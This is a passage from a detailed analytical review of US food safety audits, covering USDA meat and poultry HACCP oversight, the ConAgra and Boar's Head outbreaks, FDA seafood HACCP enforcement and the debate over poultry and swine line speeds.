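The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation of the Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point System* (2000) found similar gaps. Its auditors visited 15 plants in 1999, choosing both troubled and well-run ones, and found at least one incomplete plan at 14 of them. FSIS's model plan for fully cooked products had seven critical control points, but most of the plants that made them had only one or two. Another plant had no control points in 8 of its 20 plans, saying its raw products had no significant hazards. That plant had failed its first two rounds of *Salmonella* tests. The inspector in charge told the auditors she had no problem with the plans.

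FSIS inspectors and district officials believed that plants were shortening their HACCP plans to limit oversight. But the Inspector General found that plants generally used more controls than their plans listed, and saw no flagrant breaches of hygiene. FSIS therefore could not tell from a short plan whether a plant was well run.

The same was true of test results. Plants had to notify FSIS only when a test confirmed a specific pathogen that made the product adulterated. Many stopped testing after a positive result for generic *E. coli* or *Listeria*, so they never learned whether the dangerous kind was present. Some plants at first refused to show their test data even to the Inspector General, and agreed only after long negotiations.

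The auditors wanted FSIS to turn the grant of inspection, the permission a plant needs to operate, into a signed contract that set out the government's access to records. FSIS broadly agreed with the report, but its response was specific enough to settle only 4 of the 20 recommendations.

### What the audits could measure

A food processors' association replied that nobody could expect HACCP to start "without occasional hitches" and that FSIS did not need new powers such as fines. Just Food gave the industry's main defence in its headline, *OIG Report “Not a Safety Indicator” for Nation’s Meat and Poultry Supply*.

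The industry was right that the audit did not measure safety. Auditors can establish whether a plant wrote the required plan and whether an inspector carried out a check, but they did not compare illness among people who ate meat from plants with complete and incomplete plans. That comparison would be very hard to make because investigators trace few illnesses to a particular plant. In 2002 GAO cited an estimate of 76 million foodborne illnesses a year in the United States but said the share caused by contaminated meat and poultry was unknown.

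HACCP records were also unreliable evidence of safety if the plans were incomplete or inspectors were overlooking violations. GAO examined this problem next.

### Plants with no recorded violations

GAO's *Meat and Poultry* (2002) analysed FSIS's inspection database and found that inspectors had recorded no HACCP violations at 2,776 of 5,057 plants, or 55 percent, in fiscal year 2001. FSIS officials were surprised. One said no plant was perfect, and another suggested that inspectors who found nothing all year might not understand their job.

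FSIS's own reviews supported that suspicion. In three districts, reviewers found that inspectors at 51 of 56 sampled plants had failed to write up basic deficiencies, mostly a lack of evidence for the hazard analysis. FSIS also sent specialist teams to 47 plants with warning signs, including 31 that had failed *Salmonella* tests. At 42 of these plants the hazard analysis was incomplete, and 15 plants had not listed the bacterium that prompted the visit as a likely hazard. One plant had named USDA inspection as its control for a hazard, although the inspector was there to check the plant's controls.

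The specialist teams found serious problems with how 43 plants were carrying out their plans. Inspectors had recorded no HACCP violations in the previous year at 10 of these plants (23 percent), compared with 55 percent of all plants. A clean record was therefore a slightly good sign, but it was weak evidence of safety because almost a quarter of these troubled plants had one.

FSIS did not expect its inspectors to judge whether a plan was scientifically sound, because they lacked the training. It had begun appointing "consumer safety officers" to do this, but had only 32 in May 2002, when one official thought it might need 500. GAO noted that Congress had not approved FSIS's earlier request for money to hire them. After these officers reviewed 59 plants in one district, FSIS suspended 3, threatened 17 with enforcement and told 24 to reassess their plans. Those 44 plants are three-quarters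 of the ones reviewed, which is not a typical rate because the officers had reportedly started with plants that showed signs of trouble. The results still suggest that having qualified people read the plans made a difference.

### Repeat violations

Under the HACCP rules, repeated violations suggest that a plant's system is inadequate and may justify enforcement, but FSIS had not defined "repeated". GAO read 1,180 noncompliance records from 16 plants. Inspectors had marked 559 of these records as repeats. At one plant, inspectors restarted the count each calendar month. At another, they looked back four years and linked some violations to as many as 225 others. An inspector at a third plant wrote two records with the same information within two days on 23 occasions, but linked only one of the 23 pairs.

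Visible faeces were the most common repeated violation. They recurred at 11 of the 16 plants, and FSIS did not suspend inspection or withhold the USDA mark at any of them. One plant had 154 records for faeces in a year. Another had 96, and district officials said the number was "not out of line" for a large plant and that most of the spots were no more than a quarter of an inch across.

The officials' point about size is fair, but GAO selected plants where at least 8 percent of HACCP checks found a violation, and only about 4 percent of plants nationwide had a rate that high. GAO's finding that FSIS took no strong action at any of the 11 plants shows that a plant could have more than a hundred faecal violations in a year without being shut down. The finding is not evidence of how often FSIS acted in general, because GAO excluded plants that had already faced an enforcement action.

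### Suspensions that closed almost nothing

FSIS could place a suspension on hold, which let the plant keep operating while it fixed the problem. GAO examined 60 suspensions in three districts and found that FSIS had put 57 of them on hold, 28 on the day it issued them. FSIS's policy was to close such cases within 90 days. Of the 30 cases that closed after FSIS published that limit in January 2001, one met it, and the average time to close was 316 days.

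For example, FSIS suspended a plant in the Alameda district in California in October 2000 for failing to keep records of its critical control points, but put the suspension on hold the same day. Inspectors documented the same kind of failure five more times before the case closed in September 2001. FSIS suspended the plant again that December and in January 2002, but put those suspensions on hold after two days and one day, respectively. District officials recommended withdrawing inspection, but headquarters told them there was not enough cause.

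FSIS was also slow to deal with plants that failed *Salmonella* tests, even before the Supreme Beef ruling in December 2001 weakened its power over grinders. The table gives GAO's averages for plants that had failed two sets of tests and received a specialist review.

| Step | Average days |
|---|---|
| First failed set to second failed set | 198 |
| Second failed set to FSIS's review of the plant | 96 |
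| Review to FSIS's letter listing the problems | 76 |
| FSIS's letter to the plant's reply | 37 |
| Review to the result of the third set | 320 |
| First failed set to passing the third set | 608 |

FSIS took about twice as long to write its letters as the plants took to answer them. Some of the remaining delay was reasonable, because plants needed time to change their equipment and test the result. But the 608-day average covers only the 14 plants that had passed a third set, and leaves out another five that had failed it.

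GAO recommended clear criteria for repeat violations, deadlines for suspended plants and a plan to review every HACCP system. USDA accepted the recommendations but suggested changing "Better USDA Oversight" in the report's title to "Continued USDA Oversight". USDA also pointed out, fairly, that much of the evidence came from FSIS's reviews of its own work. It said that suspensions on hold were now closing in an average of 105 days, but GAO noted that this figure included sanitation cases and left out cases that were still open.

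GAO concluded that many plants seemed to be operating safely but that FSIS's oversight needed to improve. Foreman (2002), speaking for a consumer group, was harsher. In *Statement of CFA's Carol Tucker Foreman on GAO Report*, she responded to GAO's draft findings by accusing USDA of letting "irresponsible, unfit companies" keep selling meat.

### ConAgra's positive tests

In the summer of 2002, while GAO was finishing this report, ground beef from a ConAgra slaughterhouse in Greeley, Colorado, was making people ill with *E. coli* O157:H7. ConAgra recalled 354,000 pounds, then expanded the recall to some 18 million pounds about a month later. At least 46 people in 16 states fell ill, according to CIDRAP News' *FSIS, ConAgra share blame for massive 2002 beef recall* (2003), and one died, according to Marler Clark's *2002 meat recall exposed perilous gaps in safety net* (2003). The Inspector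 General concluded that neither ConAgra nor FSIS had effectively carried out its responsibilities under HACCP.

ConAgra had designed its HACCP system on the assumption that *E. coli* O157:H7, the bacterium that caused the outbreak, was unlikely to occur, so the company did not have to set a critical control point for it. An inspector verifying such a plan would visit its control points, compare the measurements with the limits and look for gaps in the records. The plant could pass all these checks even if contaminated meat was leaving with the USDA mark on it.

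The carcass tests in ConAgra's HACCP programme found no *E. coli* O157:H7 in 2001 or 2002, which would have further reassured an inspector. ConAgra also tested beef trim, the offcuts that go into ground beef, but kept those tests outside the programme. CIDRAP News reports that the trim tests found the bacterium at least 63 times in 2002.

The difference may be because trim from many animals ends up in the same bin. Suppose one carcass in 200 carries the bacterium. A test of a single carcass will nearly always be negative, but a bin with meat from 100 carcasses will contain some contaminated meat about 39 percent of the time. The tests ConAgra left out of its HACCP programme may therefore have been the more informative ones.

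| Test | What it found | What inspectors could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| ConAgra's carcass tests, inside the HACCP programme | No *E. coli* O157:H7 in 2001 or 2002 | Review the results as part of checking the programme |
| ConAgra's trim tests, outside the programme | At least 63 positives in 2002 | Knew of some, but thought they had no authority to review them |
| FSIS's own tests | None, because plants that tested for themselves were exempt until September 2002 | Nothing to review |

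ConAgra therefore held the positive results, and some inspectors knew about some of them before the recall. The inspectors believed they could not review a company's private tests or use them to make ConAgra reassess its plan. GAO had found the same misunderstanding in its 1999 survey. According to Fox News, the auditors said the law required inspectors to review the results available to them, but blamed some of the inspectors' failures on gaps in the system.

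It is harder to establish exactly when inspectors could have seen each result. According to the audit, as quoted by CIDRAP News, both ConAgra and FSIS had data from January 2001 onward showing that the bacterium was "becoming a continuous problem". Marler Clark reports that Swift & Co., which later bought the plant, replied that it shared its tests voluntarily. If FSIS got results only when a company chose to share them, it could not be sure of seeing the worst ones.

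The hazard missing from the plan explains only part of the failure. Inspectors had repeatedly cited the plant for visible faeces, and each time FSIS accepted small remedies, such as more supervision or retraining an employee. According to auditors quoted by Fox News, supervisors also did not always respond when inspectors raised concerns about faeces and positive tests. A complete plan might have revealed the danger sooner, but FSIS would still have had to act on it.

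The Inspector General's audit, *Food Safety and Inspection Service Oversight of Production Process and Recall*, made 31 recommendations. They included giving FSIS access to all of a plant's pathogen tests, even those the plant ran for customers, and setting criteria for when repeated violations should lead to enforcement. The Inspector General accepted FSIS's responses to 10 recommendations and rejected the rest because FSIS did not promise specific action.

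The ConAgra audit covered only one plant, and Garry McKee, the head of FSIS, called it an isolated case that reflected conditions more than a year old. But earlier audits had already found hazards missing from HACCP plans, test results kept private and repeat violations left unpunished at other plants. Lovera (2003), writing for the campaign group Public Citizen in *Inspector General Report Confirms That Meat Inspection Program is Ineffective*, overstated the findings when she said the audit confirmed that HACCP as a whole did not protect consumers.

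In September 2002, FSIS stopped exempting plants from its *E. coli* O157:H7 tests. In October, it ordered meat companies to reassess their HACCP plans on the assumption that the bacterium was reasonably likely to occur. Companies could no longer decide that question themselves, but the order covered only this one hazard. According to CIDRAP News, the audit reported that FSIS still did not want the authority to approve HACCP plans.

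McKee said the share of samples with the bacterium had fallen from 0.78 percent in 2002 to 0.32 percent in 2003, according to Progressive Grocer's *Audit Finds USDA Ignored E-Coli Warnings Prior to ConAgra Recall* (2003). The drop may well reflect the new policy, but FSIS had just started testing plants it used to exempt, so the samples from the two years may not be comparable.

The USDA Office of Inspector General's *HACCP* (2005) reviewed very small plants and found fewer deficiencies than before, but hazard analyses were still incomplete. In a later follow-up, the office was still concerned about whether inspectors wrote noncompliance records and linked similar ones.

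### Boar's Head

Inspectors at the Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, recorded unsanitary conditions before people fell ill. The 2024 outbreak came from liverwurst containing *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that can grow in a refrigerator. It caused 61 illnesses and 10 deaths, according to Agri-Pulse.

Inspectors recorded 69 instances of noncompliance at the plant between 1 August 2023 and 2 August 2024, and Meat+Poultry reports that other records showed violations as early as 2022. The records described insects, mould and meat residue on equipment, but the plant was still operating when the outbreak began. In a September 2024 letter, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the Inspector General to investigate how USDA had handled the violations.

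Jarratt's total of 69 records in a year was not extraordinary. The 16 frequent violators in GAO's 2002 sample had between 9 and 173 each, counting only HACCP violations. A supervisor who looked only at the total might not have seen an emergency. The inspectors' descriptions were more alarming than the total, especially because people eat the plant's products without cooking them.

FSIS also ran its own tests at the plant every month, its highest frequency, but did not detect the problem (Beach 2025, *Food Safety and Inspection Service reports on Boar's Head investigation*). Monthly samples can miss occasional contamination. If 1 percent of packages contained *Listeria* and FSIS tested one random package a month, it would have about an 11 percent chance of picking a contaminated one in a year. If 5 percent did, the chance would be 46 percent. Maryland's health department found *Listeria* in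 a Boar's Head sample in July 2024, and the recall followed.

In January, FSIS (2025) reviewed its own conduct and conditions at the company's other plants. It identified sampling, inspector training and *Listeria* policy as areas to improve, along with oversight of federal plants where state employees do the inspecting, as they did at Jarratt. Blumenthal and Representative Rosa DeLauro criticized USDA for not acting sooner. Fortune (2025) reported that the Inspector General was reviewing the agency's handling of the case and that the Justice Department was considering criminal charges.

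An outside review matters here because FSIS was judging its own decisions. But the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), which covers April to September 2025, lists only one safety audit of FSIS, about a programme for shipping meat between states. More inspection records came out in 2026, and *Boar's Head inspection documents show years of safety problems preceded outbreak* (Beach, 2026) describes them as further evidence of violations at the plant. The food safety lawyer Bill Marler asked USDA about the status of the criminal investigation and received 78 pages. In *I asked USDA where the Boar's Head criminal investigation stands* (2026), Marler called them "damning" but said they did not answer his question.

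In January 2025, FSIS announced that it would test for more species of *Listeria*. Most of them are harmless, but they grow in similar places to the dangerous species, so finding one can reveal a sanitation problem before the dangerous species appears. When Boar's Head prepared to reopen the Jarratt plant in August 2025, FSIS took over inspection from Virginia and planned 90 days of closer monitoring, according to *USDA Taking Over Boar’s Head Inspections From State Officials* (Henderson, 2025). *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026) reported a further expansion of testing that October. Testing at deli counters may catch contamination that a plant missed, but some of the food may already have reached customers by then.

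FSIS may have fewer people to do this work, since it reportedly lost 786 staff between January 2025 and June 2026. It had about 7,500 inspectors in 2002, but the 786 may include people in other jobs, and the loss doesn't necessarily mean that FSIS inspected plants less. The share of scheduled checks that inspectors complete would be a better measure. In 2000, the Inspector General found that field staff left more than 17 percent of their assigned tasks undone, although many of those tasks were on the schedule only because FSIS had not updated its information about the plants.

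## Audits of seafood HACCP, where no inspector is on site

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most seafood and does not keep inspectors in the plants. It made HACCP compulsory for seafood processors on 18 December 1997 (FDA, *HACCP Regulation for Fish and Fishery Products*, 1999), a few weeks before the largest meat plants had to comply. GAO audited the programme in 2001 and found that more than half of the companies' plans had serious gaps, and that FDA inspectors often did not see the product they had come to check.

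### How the seafood rule differs from the meat rule

FDA published its seafood HACCP rule in the Federal Register as *Procedures for the Safe and Sanitary Processing and Importing of Fish* (1995). As in meat plants, companies write their own HACCP plans. The main differences are in how the government checks their work.

| | Meat and poultry (USDA) | Seafood (FDA), around 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | On slaughter lines all day, and in processing plants at least once a shift | Unannounced visit about once a year |
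| Permission to operate | Plant needs a grant of inspection | No duty even to register |
| Government approval of the plan before use | None | None |
| Companies without a plan | USDA knew of no type of plant without likely hazards | Allowed if the inspector agrees that no hazard is likely |
| Imports | USDA must certify the exporting country's safety system | Importers keep records about their foreign suppliers |
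| Regular bacterial testing to judge the programme | *Salmonella*, with a baseline from before HACCP | None |

According to FDA (2001), inspectors visited each processor about once every four years before HACCP and annually afterwards. *GAO gives failing grade to FDA seafood HACCP program*, from the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), gives the interval after HACCP as one or two years. Either way, the rule at first brought more government inspection, and seafood companies did not take over work from resident inspectors.

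Neither American rule required advance approval of plans, but Canada and Chile reviewed seafood plans before companies could use them. Both countries also required a written hazard analysis, which FDA did not. Chilean officials told GAO that they wanted to know why a company had included or excluded each hazard.

FDA did not have a full list of seafood companies. It knew of about 3,600 and looked for others in newspapers and the Yellow Pages. GAO later reported that a 2002 bioterrorism law made registration compulsory.

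### What GAO found in 2001

GAO randomly sampled 97 of the 1,411 seafood inspections in FDA's Florida, New England and Seattle districts in fiscal year 1999. It also analysed national inspection data, 227 warning letters and a year of FDA's importer inspection forms.

The best-known figure is FDA's report that the share of firms with a complete plan rose from 31 percent in 1998 to 44 percent in 1999. But the 44 percent seems to leave out companies that needed a plan and had none. Of 3,525 products that inspectors checked in 1999, 1,055 needed no plan, 542 needed one but had none, 1,080 had a plan with serious deficiencies, and 848 had a complete plan. Those 848 are 44 percent of the products that had a plan, but 34 percent of the products that needed one.

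| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete plans among existing plans | 848 of 1,928 | 44% |
| Complete plans among products that needed one | 848 of 2,470 | 34% |
| Complete plans among all products checked | 848 of 3,525 | 24% |
| Complete plan, or no plan needed | 1,903 of 3,525 | 54% |

CSPI gave the 24 percent figure to a Senate committee, according to its *U.S. seafood-safety system "unworthy of public support"*. FDA said over half of processors had succeeded "in all elements", which matches the last row. The 34 percent figure is probably the most useful, because it counts a missing plan as a failure and leaves out companies that were not required to write one.

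FDA objected that this was a demanding test, since one inadequate component made the whole plan incomplete. The objection is fair, but some of the gaps were dangerous. For cooked, ready-to-eat seafood, 40 percent of plans lacked adequate time and temperature limits, so *Listeria* might survive. The figures also don't show how much seafood came from companies with bad plans. According to the National Academies, fewer than 20 percent of seafood firms made over 80 percent of the products.

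In GAO's own sample, about 55 percent of products with a plan had at least one serious violation, with a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Inadequate monitoring records were the most common problem, at 31 percent, while 16 percent of products had a plan that missed a likely hazard.

In about 48 percent of inspections, give or take 14 points, the company was not processing the chosen product that day, so the inspector reviewed paperwork instead. Inspectors were supposed to come back, according to FDA's manual, but they generally didn't, and district officials blamed a shortage of staff. Records are a poor substitute for watching the work, particularly when the instruments behind them may be wrong. Inspectors found badly calibrated thermometers or other instruments in about 30 percent of the reports that covered calibration. If a cooler's thermometer reads too low, the log can show safe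 temperatures while the fish spoils.

### Companies without a plan

GAO also questioned how readily FDA excused companies from writing a plan. Of the 1,055 exemptions, 516 were for products at warehouses and repacking firms, where inspectors had decided that storage posed no significant hazard. Tuna, mahi-mahi and bluefish can form scombrotoxin if they get too warm, and cooking does not destroy the toxin. FDA replied that most warehouses did not handle such high-risk fish and that modern freezers stay cold through a power cut. GAO still thought many of the 516 should have had plans, but did not say how many.

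The 542 products with no plan are clearer failures, because FDA's inspectors had found a likely hazard. The companies may have misjudged the hazard or ignored the rule.

FDA itself kept methylmercury, a poison that harms the developing brain, out of the plans by telling companies and inspectors not to list it as reasonably likely to occur. Yet in 1998 and 1999, 9 of 18 samples of imported shark and swordfish reached or exceeded FDA's limit. FDA answered that most commercial species contained very little and that people seldom ate shark or swordfish because those fish were expensive. But it was also advising pregnant women to avoid four species, including those two. A company that followed FDA's guidance would have left methylmercury out of its plan, so the omission did not result from letting companies decide.

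### Slow letters and missing measurements

FDA responded to serious violations mainly with warning letters, which threatened seizure or a court order if the company did not fix the problem. Headquarters was supposed to approve each letter within 15 working days. In 2000 it missed that deadline for 49 of 52 letters and took 73 days on average. Part of the delay came from poor drafting, since headquarters had approved only 5 percent of the districts' drafts as written.

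FDA had no baseline measurements from before HACCP, so it could not tell whether contamination had fallen. It argued that seafood, unlike meat, had no single widespread hazard to measure. GAO answered that scombrotoxin and ciguatoxin (a toxin in some tropical reef fish) had caused 88 percent of seafood outbreaks in 1997, so FDA could have measured the most important hazards separately. FDA later surveyed seafood for *Salmonella*, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented, although that survey would not show whether HACCP was controlling either toxin.

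FDA agreed with six of the eight recommendations in GAO's draft report. It refused to set deadlines for agreements with other countries about the safety of their exports. It also refused to bring more fishing vessels under HACCP, saying that most did too little processing to create significant hazards. FDA complained that GAO's outbreak figures made seafood look riskier than meat. Seafood caused 26 of the 169 outbreaks with a known source in 1997, but only 108 people fell ill from it, compared with 619 from meat and 353 from poultry. GAO added those numbers to the final report.

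### Did the plans improve?

On 13 February 2001, the day GAO released its audit, FDA announced a "mid-course correction". It would concentrate on companies that had no plan and on those that needed to control bacteria or histamine, which causes scombroid poisoning. These companies would get more inspections and laboratory tests, and eventually face enforcement. In April, FDA told inspectors to visit when a plant was likely to be in production and to return if it was not.

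FDA's evaluations found the following percentages for domestic processors. The figures from 2006 onward come from a separate evaluation with slightly different definitions, so small differences between 2001 and 2006 may not reflect real changes.

| Measure | 1998 | 1999 | 2001 | 2006 | 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a plan when they needed one | 68 | 78 | 82 | 87 | 91 | 86 |
| Plan identified all significant hazards | 66 | 83 | 86 | 90 | 85 | 80 |
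| Carried out monitoring adequately | 72 | 78 | 77 | 78 | 78 | 74 |
| Kept adequate monitoring records | 71 | 69 | 70 | 79 | 78 | 74 |

The plans improved quickly at first, but monitoring records did not. In *Letter from Center Director*, Levitt presented the results to 2001 as steady progress and put about 85 percent of firms "in compliance", including firms with violations that FDA had left them to correct voluntarily. The evaluation his letter introduced was more candid about the slowdown. It suggested that the companies most willing and able to comply had already done so, and that FDA might need enforcement to make the rest comply. It also suggested that some of the worse monitoring results might be due to inspectors having begun to look harder at whether companies followed their plans.

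In its evaluation for 2006 to 2014, FDA reported that domestic seafood inspections had fallen 64 percent, from 2,338 a year to 845. If there were still about 4,100 processors, as in 2001, the average interval between visits would have grown from 21 months to nearly five years, which is longer than before HACCP.

Plan quality slipped after 2010. FDA thought companies were adjusting to its new hazard guide, published in April 2011, and it was also choosing riskier companies to inspect. Either could explain the lower scores, so they do not prove that the industry got worse. The new guide required controls for allergen labelling, and the share of inspections in which a company needed no plan fell from 25 percent in 2011 to 10 percent in 2014. Many companies had gone without a plan because FDA had not yet told them that allergens were a hazard requiring one.

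### Imported seafood

Imports were harder to check, and by 2002 they supplied more than 80 percent of the seafood Americans ate. An importer had to keep a written product specification and take at least one step to verify its supplier, such as getting a copy of the foreign company's HACCP plan with a written guarantee. In 1999, importers had the required documents for only 27 percent of the products that FDA checked.

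Even when importers had the documents, the foreign plan could be inadequate. Importers presented 66 HACCP plans during the 1999 inspections. Thirteen covered fish that can form scombrotoxin, but only six of those listed it as a likely hazard. Eight covered species that can carry ciguatoxin, and none of those listed it.

In its January 2004 follow-up, GAO estimated that importers now had the right documents for 48 percent of products, plus or minus 12 points. FDA had inspected 108 foreign companies in 2002, up from 37 in 1999. At that rate, it would need 120 years to visit each of the roughly 13,000 foreign suppliers once. FDA tested about 1.2 percent of imported seafood products.

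FDA was also slow to act on what its inspectors found. They found serious violations at 40 of the 99 foreign companies whose records GAO reviewed. FDA sent warning letters to 20 of them, after an average of 157 days. For six companies with serious safety problems, FDA took an average of 348 days to alert staff at the ports. FDA officials called the delays unacceptable and blamed staff changes and new work on bioterrorism.

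GAO wanted FDA to make agreements with countries whose safety systems were as good as the American one, so that inspectors could concentrate on the others. FDA still had none for seafood other than shellfish such as oysters and clams. It said such agreements took too much work and would add little safety, because foreign companies already had to follow HACCP. That answer is weak because FDA could confirm compliance at so few of those companies.

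Later audits found related problems. In 2017, GAO examined residues of drugs that fish farmers use. It advised FDA to seek agreements with other countries to test seafood exported to the United States, FreightWaves' *GAO* reports. GAO also wanted FDA and FSIS, which had taken over catfish inspection, to coordinate their test methods and residue limits.

Another GAO audit covered import alerts, which list products that FDA can detain at the border without examining them. GAO reviewed 274 decisions to remove companies from seven of these lists and recommended that FDA check whether it was meeting its own goals for sampling and inspections. The economist Sven Anders said in The Counter's *Most seafood imports flagged for food safety violations never get audited* that FDA would need money for more inspectors and government laboratories. In 2021, twenty years after its first seafood audit, GAO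 was still asking FDA to check whether warning letters worked. It suggested that FDA aim to do follow-up inspections within six months, according to The Regulatory Review's *Something Fishy About Seafood Inspection* (2021).

### Missed inspection targets

The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 requires FDA to inspect high-risk domestic food plants at least every three years and others at least every five. In January 2025, GAO reported that FDA had missed these targets every year from fiscal year 2018 to 2023. FDA came close in the first two years, but in 2021, during the pandemic, it missed 49 percent of the high-risk plants due for inspection. These figures cover all food FDA regulates, and about one inspection in six concerned seafood.

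Nearly a third of the domestic inspections that FDA counted toward its targets were attempts that inspectors could not carry out, for example because the plant was not operating that day. FDA said that these visits often confirmed that a plant had closed, which helped keep its list accurate. But the visits gave FDA no information about how open plants were handling food.

FDA averaged 917 foreign inspections a year against a target of 19,200. Officials called the target unrealistic but had not proposed another. GAO suggested that Congress order FDA to work out how many foreign inspections were enough, but Congress had not acted by February 2026.

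Foreign inspections have since fallen further. *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts* (Waldman and Roberts, 2025) found that they were at their lowest level since 2011, excluding the pandemic, and current and former officials blamed staff cuts. *Cyclospora outbreak followed years of declining FDA foreign inspections* (Perrone, 2026) reported that they had fallen by nearly 35 percent since 2019. FDA was testing one-day inspections, but former officials did not think these could replace visits that can take a week or more. Susan Mayne, FDA's former food director, pointed out that inspections could never be the only safeguard for so many imports and that FDA also checks food at the border and inspects importers.

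### Company-written plans or too few inspectors?

Meat plants had inspectors every day, yet nearly all the plants that USDA's auditors visited in 1999 had incomplete HACCP plans. The plants visited were not a random sample, but they show that daily inspection did not ensure good plans. This suggests that too few visits were not the main reason for bad HACCP plans.

Inspectors' authority and training may matter more. Meat inspectors had no say over a plant's plan. FDA's seafood inspectors came rarely, but they assessed the hazards themselves and could consult a guide that listed hazards by species. The share of seafood plans that identified every relevant hazard rose from 66 to 86 percent in three years. Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway as companies got used to the rule.

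The shortage of inspectors better explains why FDA missed companies altogether, reviewed paperwork when a plant was idle and relied on importers' files. A better-written plan would not have solved any of these problems. An inspector who is in a meat plant every day can at least watch the work and compare it with the records.

Both agencies were slow to enforce their rules. FSIS had inspectors on site, but its letters to meat plants that kept failing *Salmonella* tests took about as long as FDA's warning letters, although the two delays are measured from different points. CSPI's Caroline Smith DeWaal therefore gave USDA too much credit when she told senators that it was "properly monitoring and enforcing" HACCP, though she was right that USDA had more people in the plants and better data on bacteria.

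Canada and Chile also had seafood companies write their own plans, but government inspectors visited at least once a quarter. A government can evidently let companies write the plans and still inspect the companies often. GAO did not compare contamination or illness in the three countries, so the effect of the extra checks on safety is unknown.

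## From pilot to rule: the poultry and swine systems and the fight over line speed

In 2014, FSIS let all young-chicken and turkey plants adopt the pilot's division of work through the New Poultry Inspection System (NPIS). It did the same for pig plants in 2019 through the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS). In both systems, plant employees sort the carcasses and fewer federal inspectors work on the line. Opponents failed to get either system struck down, but in 2021 a union of plant workers got the speed limit for pigs restored because FSIS had not considered comments about injuries. In February 2026, FSIS proposed raising the limit for chickens from 140 to 175 birds a minute and removing the limit for pigs.

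### What the two rules changed

FSIS's *Modernization of Poultry Slaughter Inspection* (2014) listed four aims for the poultry rule: fewer bacteria on the meat, more effective inspection, better use of the agency's resources, and fewer obstacles to innovation. FSIS had proposed replacing several older inspection systems, but the final rule let plants keep them.

An NPIS plant works like the revised chicken pilot: a single inspector checks carcasses after the sorters, and other inspectors work away from the line. The swine system follows the hog pilot, in which employees also sorted the live pigs before a federal inspector saw them. FSIS published advice on training sorters but still did not require a course or a test.

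The rules also changed bacterial testing, including at plants that kept an older inspection system. In 1996 FSIS required every slaughter plant to test for generic *E. coli*. Now each plant chooses which microbes to test for, and may pick a general count of bacteria instead of a species that makes people ill. Most plants must sample at two points on the line, so they can check whether their washes and treatments are working. But outsiders will struggle to compare plants that use different tests.

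Plants must also write procedures for keeping faeces and gut bacteria off the meat throughout slaughter. A poultry plant may put these in its HACCP plan, its sanitation procedures or another routine programme. This gives plants some of the freedom that worried GAO in 1999, when it found companies leaving hazards out of their HACCP plans because other programmes covered them.

FSIS still tests chicken carcasses for *Salmonella* itself, against a limit of 9.8 percent. It had stopped routine *Salmonella* testing of market hogs before the 2019 rule, because a 2010–2011 survey found the bacterium on only about 1.7 percent of chilled carcasses. That was a sensible way to save money, but it removed the outside measurement that FSIS had paired with company plans in 1996. Under the 2019 rule, a hog plant could sort its own carcasses, choose its microbial tests and set its line speed, with no government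 carcass limit for *Salmonella*.

### Seconds per carcass

Under the Streamlined Inspection System, one of the older systems for chickens, four inspectors share a line of 140 birds a minute, so each sees 35. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026) gives the speeds in the table. The time per bird is 60 seconds divided by the number of birds each inspector sees in a minute.

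| System | Birds a minute | Inspectors on the line | Seconds per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streamlined, chickens | 140 | 4 | 1.7 |
| NPIS, chickens | 140 | 1 | 0.43 |
| NPIS, chickens, with a waiver or under the 2026 proposal | 175 | 1 | 0.34 |
| NPIS, turkeys | 55 | 1 | 1.1 |
| NPIS, turkeys, under the 2026 proposal | 60 | 1 | 1.0 |

Most of the lost inspection time comes from switching to the new system. When a chicken plant switches at 140 birds a minute, the inspector's time per bird falls by 75 percent. Speeding up to 175 cuts it by another 0.09 seconds.

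FSIS argues that the inspector needs less time because sorters have already removed, washed and trimmed the bad birds. This is reasonable, since looking for the few birds that sorters missed is simpler than checking organs and directing employees to trim defects. But the data FSIS cites to support faster lines, such as *Salmonella* results and noncompliance records, measure how whole plants performed, not what share of bad birds the carcass inspector catches in a third of a second.

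Faster lines also reduce the share of birds that inspectors check away from the line, unless inspectors check more birds. In the pilot, inspectors examined 80 birds a shift. Over an eight-hour shift, that would be one bird in 840 at 140 birds a minute and one in 1,050 at 175.

Swine lines run more slowly than poultry lines, and the number of inspectors matters more on them. At the old limit of 1,106 pigs an hour, one passes every 3.3 seconds. At 1,450, the highest speed FSIS later allowed in a trial, one passes every 2.5 seconds. Joe Ferguson, a retired hog inspector, described a cut from seven line inspectors to three. Together with the increase in speed, that cut would reduce the inspectors' combined time per pig from about 23 seconds to about 7.

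### Waivers for faster chicken lines

FSIS first proposed a limit of 175 birds a minute for NPIS chicken plants, the speed it had allowed in the pilot. After reading the public comments, it set the limit at 140 until it had seen how plants outside the pilot coped, but let the 20 pilot plants continue at up to 175. The National Chicken Council, the industry's trade association, complained in *USDA finalizes poultry inspection modernization rule* (2014) that "politics have trumped sound science". It said that plants in Brazil, Canada, Germany and elsewhere ran at 200 or more.

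In 2017 the council asked FSIS to let plants run at any speed at which they could keep control of their process. FSIS refused, but in 2018 it began granting individual waivers for up to 175. A plant qualified only if it met these conditions:

- It had operated under NPIS for a year and complied with the system's requirements.
- Its *Salmonella* results were at or below the national limit.
- It had a clean recent record, with no public health alert or related enforcement action in the previous 120 days.
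- It could show that its new equipment or methods would maintain or improve food safety at the higher speed.

Once approved, the plant had to test for *Salmonella* at least weekly and for general bacteria daily, and send FSIS the results along with the line speed at the time. FSIS gave the pilot plants 120 days to meet the same conditions, and 18 of the 20 did.

L.A. Cox (2021), in a peer-reviewed study done under contract to FSIS, analysed a year of data from 97 NPIS chicken plants. *Salmonella* and food safety violations were not significantly more common at plants with line-speed waivers than at slower plants without them. This is useful evidence against a large effect of speed, and FSIS relies on it heavily.

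However, FSIS had given waivers only to plants with good *Salmonella* results and clean records. These plants could therefore have matched the others even if speeding up had made them somewhat worse. Cox's statistical adjustments may have removed some of this bias, but probably not all. Several plants with waivers also ran at only 140 to 160 birds a minute, so the study is weaker evidence about running at 175 birds a minute. Plants reported their speed with each test, so FSIS could learn more by comparing faster and slower runs at the same plant.

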